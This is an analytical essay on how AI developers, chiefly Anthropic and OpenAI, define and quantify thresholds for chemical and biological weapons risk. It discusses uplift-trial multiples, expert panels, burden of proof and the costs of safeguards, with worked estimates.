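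### Anthropic's case against a number

In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic argued that nobody had yet shown from experience that AI could help individuals make and use these weapons. Without real-world statistics, it could not confidently state the probability of a catastrophe or the expected damage, so it had no precise target for how strong its safeguards should be. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely ways that AI could help an attacker and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected a stricter reading of its policy that would have required it to block every path or make its safeguards 100 percent effective. The policy called for proportionate measures and was written with the expectation that some defences would fail.

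This is a good argument against presenting a number as a measurement. It is a weaker argument against writing down a rough estimate, because Anthropic can't pick out the most likely paths without comparing probabilities at least informally. For one part of the problem, the company published a forecast that publicly known jailbreaks able to defeat its filters across the whole subject would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it had not learned of any in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers found privately. The forecast was useful and people could check it, but it doesn't give the remaining risk, because attackers may not spread their efforts evenly over the days.

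In a footnote to its 2025 article on biological risk, Anthropic calls the size of the risk, and even whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it, "a source of healthy debate" within the company.

Righetti took the opposite approach in his GovAI study and published all his inputs. A reader who doubts his attempt rate for biology PhDs, for example, can change it and recalculate the risk, which isn't possible with a verbal rating such as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's February report cites Righetti's study to support its statement that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of chemical and biological attacks, but it doesn't repeat his sevenfold estimate.

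An incident from the August 2026 Risk Report shows what a rough number can add. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that this made the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worse in retrospect, though it did not rise above "low".

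Readers can't tell from the rating whether the gap mattered much. 50,000 people would be 0.25% of the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model. If they were typical graduates, a rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates a year would mean about one attempt every 670 years, and most attempts would fail. The estimate would be wrong if the people with access were unusual, and no one could defend it as a measurement. But it gives some idea of scale, and anyone who thinks the gap was more serious can say which input they would change.

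People may still quote such a number without its assumptions, as TIME did in a headline. Raman and colleagues also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line, which is a reason to publish the range with its inputs.

### A multiple as an alarm line

Anthropic has come closest to a numerical rule in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Under its thresholds for the plan-writing trial described earlier, the model would create significant additional risk if people using it scored at least five times as high as people with only the internet, and the risk would stay acceptable if they scored no more than 2.8 times as high.

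| Model | Score relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times |

All three results were on the acceptable side of 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection, because its result was close enough to 2.8 that the company could not rule out the danger. This was reasonable, because the trial was too small to show which side of 2.8 the model was really on. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary safeguards.

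The trial was only part of the evidence. Biodefence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On two automated virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as reassuring, one above 80 percent as a sign of danger, and anything between as a reason to investigate further. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other.

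The system card attributes the figures 2.8 and 5 to "our threat analysis" but doesn't show the calculation alongside the trial. It also says that written trials are much weaker evidence than real-world performance, and that Anthropic used a similar limit anyway to be cautious. Using that limit is cautious only if models help people more in written trials than in practice.

We can use the dilution rule to work out what the lines would mean for overall risk. The table is based on the unrealistic assumptions that multiplying a plan's score also multiplies a lone actor's chance of success and that nobody else benefits.

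| Lone actors' share of baseline risk | Rise in overall risk at 2.8 times | Rise at 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 33% | 60% | 133% |
| 50% | 90% | 200% |

An "acceptable" result could therefore mean a 9 percent or a 90 percent increase, depending on a share that the card doesn't give. Anthropic may have thought that better plans would improve real attacks much less, which would make all these figures too high. Either way, the company needed some view of how marks relate to attacks and how large an increase is tolerable.

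Anthropic has since changed how it uses the line. Its February 2026 Risk Report gives 2.8 as the threshold for stricter protection and doesn't mention the second line at 5. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the old result for Opus 4 instead. Any model that does at least as well as Opus 4 on automated tests now gets the stricter safeguards, and Anthropic runs the expensive trials only on weaker models that might not need the safeguards. This makes sense if the only decision is whether to apply those safeguards, but anyone estimating the percentage has no current multiple for the models most likely to help novices.

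In one trial for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, biologists with doctorates used a model to plan a difficult task, and Anthropic counted the critical failures in their plans instead of scoring them. Anthropic would treat an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per plan as evidence that the model was below the threshold, and the average was 5.6.

This line is easier to interpret, because a single critical failure should stop a plan from working. If failures occur independently and at random, an average of 1.8 per plan leaves e^−1.8, or about 17 percent, of plans with none, while an average of 5.6 leaves about 0.4 percent. The line would thus allow roughly one plan in six to be free of critical failures before the result became worrying. Real mistakes probably cluster in the plans of weaker participants, which would make the share of plans without critical failures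 higher at the same average.

### Words, experts and fixed levels of damage

A model crosses the higher threshold in Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from the design of a novel weapon to its use. According to footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, there might be hundreds of such specialists, and the consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. But the definition doesn't specify how often the team would have to succeed, so a one in 20 chance of success and a 19 in 20 chance could both count.

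The two thresholds also leave a gap. The lower one covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science. Read literally, the definitions mean that a model that helped only people with biology PhDs make known weapons would cross neither threshold. Yet on Righetti's inputs, PhDs account for most of the lone-actor risk. In practice, a model that helped PhDs would probably help graduates too, so the gap matters mainly because it reveals an assumption about who poses the risk. Raman and colleagues point out more generally that capability thresholds can include an unstated tolerance for risk.

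Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the same policy, when it has a baseline for comparison. One of its tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has become twice as fast as it was before AI contributed significantly. Researchers have measured AI progress for years, but there are almost no biological catastrophes on record.

Expert panels can consider evidence that doesn't fit a single score. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave the Deloitte specialists no fixed threshold and asked whether releasing the model without stricter safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Reaching a decision is harder when the experts disagree. In another trial for the higher threshold, biologists used a model to write reports on novel workflows. Anthropic's February report says that some examples concerned some of the experts, but none concerned all of them. It doesn't say how many concerned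 experts would have been enough to raise an alarm. If every expert had to be concerned, each one added to the panel would make an alarm less likely.

Panels are also expensive and small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross the higher threshold, but says the conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people. It also says one of the automated tests may not have shown everything the model could do.

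OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition sets the minimum level of harm that a claim about risk needs. That minimum is far below the level in Anthropic's higher threshold, since COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, according to an estimate that Anthropic's February report cites.

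A harm floor doesn't limit how likely the harm may be. Almost any capable model adds a tiny chance of thousands of deaths, so the company needs a second standard to decide which chances matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the directions for safeguards against misuse fine but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

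OpenAI could replace these words with an absolute limit, for example that a model may add no more than 0.001 percentage points a year to the probability of severe harm. This would avoid dividing by an uncertain baseline, but it would still require estimating how many people attempt an attack, which is one of the most uncertain inputs.

Google DeepMind's framework is broadly similar to Anthropic's original one, according to Anthropic (2026). None of the thresholds described here is a percentage increase in overall biological risk.

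### When "cannot rule out" is enough

A company can also act as soon as it cannot show that a model is safe enough. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in August 2026, after concluding from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a new model.

Deciding without a percentage is attractive because nobody has to settle the size of the risk first. In a February 2026 post about its policy, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials have not resolved this, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

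Whether this is a good rule depends mostly on how much the response costs. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the inconvenience to legitimate researchers, and that a government would normally spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. The safeguards are worth having if they prevent five expected deaths a year. Righetti's baseline for lone actors is 2,000 expected deaths a year, so preventing an increase of 0.25 percent would be enough. At the bottom of his range, where the baseline is 146 deaths, the safeguards would have to prevent an increase of about 3.4 percent. A company whose safeguards would prevent the whole increase therefore doesn't need to know whether it is 5 percent or 20. Even a one in four chance of a 20 percent increase, with no increase otherwise, would justify those safeguards at either baseline.

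Now suppose the response is a long pause in releases, at a cost of $10 billion a year. To justify that cost, the pause would have to prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, which is half of Righetti's central baseline, 3 percent of his highest estimate and nearly seven times his lowest. The sizes of the increase and the baseline could both change this decision, and a company can't justify the pause merely by saying it can't rule out a danger. Anthropic reported that its stricter safeguards had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but said this might not remain true for later, more demanding ones.

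Acting under uncertainty also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other companies and governments, but it found that its case was weak because it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold.

The "cannot rule out" rule also depends on an unstated number, because no test can rule out a danger completely. A company that is 90 percent sure a model is below the threshold could follow the rule and either protect the model or not. The rule also doesn't help to compare models once the danger can't be ruled out for any of them. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the lower threshold and gave it the same level of protection as Claude Opus 4.8. Readers can learn from this that both models need safeguards, but not how much more dangerous one would be than the other without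 them.

### Who has to prove what

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower chemical and biological threshold but not the higher one. It nevertheless introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 against both kinds of risk. In July, it reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Claude Opus 5, and it later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

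It is hard to prove that a model has crossed the higher threshold. The threshold describes the whole process of creating and using a novel weapon, so the only direct test would be unethical. Researchers can test separate parts of the process, but a sceptic can always point to a part that they haven't tested or that the model did badly, and one such part is enough to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The standard of proof therefore favours "not crossed", even when everyone involved is honest.

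Suppose a threshold requires five separate abilities, and the test for each one detects it 90 percent of the time when a model has it. If the test results are independent, a model with all five abilities will pass all five tests only 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). A company that requires proof of every ability would then miss a dangerous model 41 percent of the time.

The "cannot rule out" rule makes the opposite mistake. If a model has none of the five abilities, but each test gives a worrying result one time in ten, at least one test will cause concern 41 percent of the time. A company that requires reassurance on every test would then put unnecessary restrictions on a harmless model. (Both calculations assume that the tests' errors are independent.)

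The evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the higher threshold was mixed. Its models beat human experts on three automated tests of biological creativity and data analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the upper limit on three of six computational tasks. However, the biologists' plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and specialists who questioned the model found it fast and knowledgeable but not consistently able to produce new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model had not yet reached the threshold.

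It was reasonable to give the trial with biologists more weight than the automated tests, because the trial was closer to real work. The later outside review reached the same view about Mythos 5.1, which is some evidence that Anthropic is not simply using the burden of proof to avoid an unwelcome answer. But the reviewers had only the public evidence. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

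### Warning levels before the final threshold

A possible remedy is to keep the final thresholds and add earlier warning levels based on results that a company can measure. A level might depend on how quickly people finish a task with the model in an uplift trial, or on how often an expert has to correct the model's work. Knowledge and practical execution could have separate levels. The company would decide in advance what each result would trigger. Progress on one part of the process would then be a reason to add protection, and a developer that wanted to wait would have to explain why. Anthropic's virology tasks already worked a little like this in 2025, because a score between 50 and 80 percent led to further investigation.

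The levels would need their own numbers, which would be no easier to derive than the 2.8. If a company tightens its safeguards when novices finish a task in half the time, someone can fairly ask why it chose half. Removing one obstacle may also leave the risk unchanged if the same people fail at the next stage. With many levels, some would give false alarms by chance. The levels would also share the weaknesses of the tests they are based on, such as the slowness of laboratory trials.

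Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its February post says that levels set in advance turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. The July policy says that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument about safety instead. Developers can then use better evidence as it appears, but they can also decide what counts as strong after seeing the results. The policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic's preferred solution is for independent bodies to judge the arguments.

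Early warning levels are easiest to defend when the response is inexpensive. A company could promise an outside review whenever a model cuts novices' time on a task by 30 percent. It could justify that promise without knowing the baseline risk, because a false alarm would only mean paying for an unnecessary review. A promise to stop selling the model at the same point would need much better evidence that a 30 percent time saving mattered.
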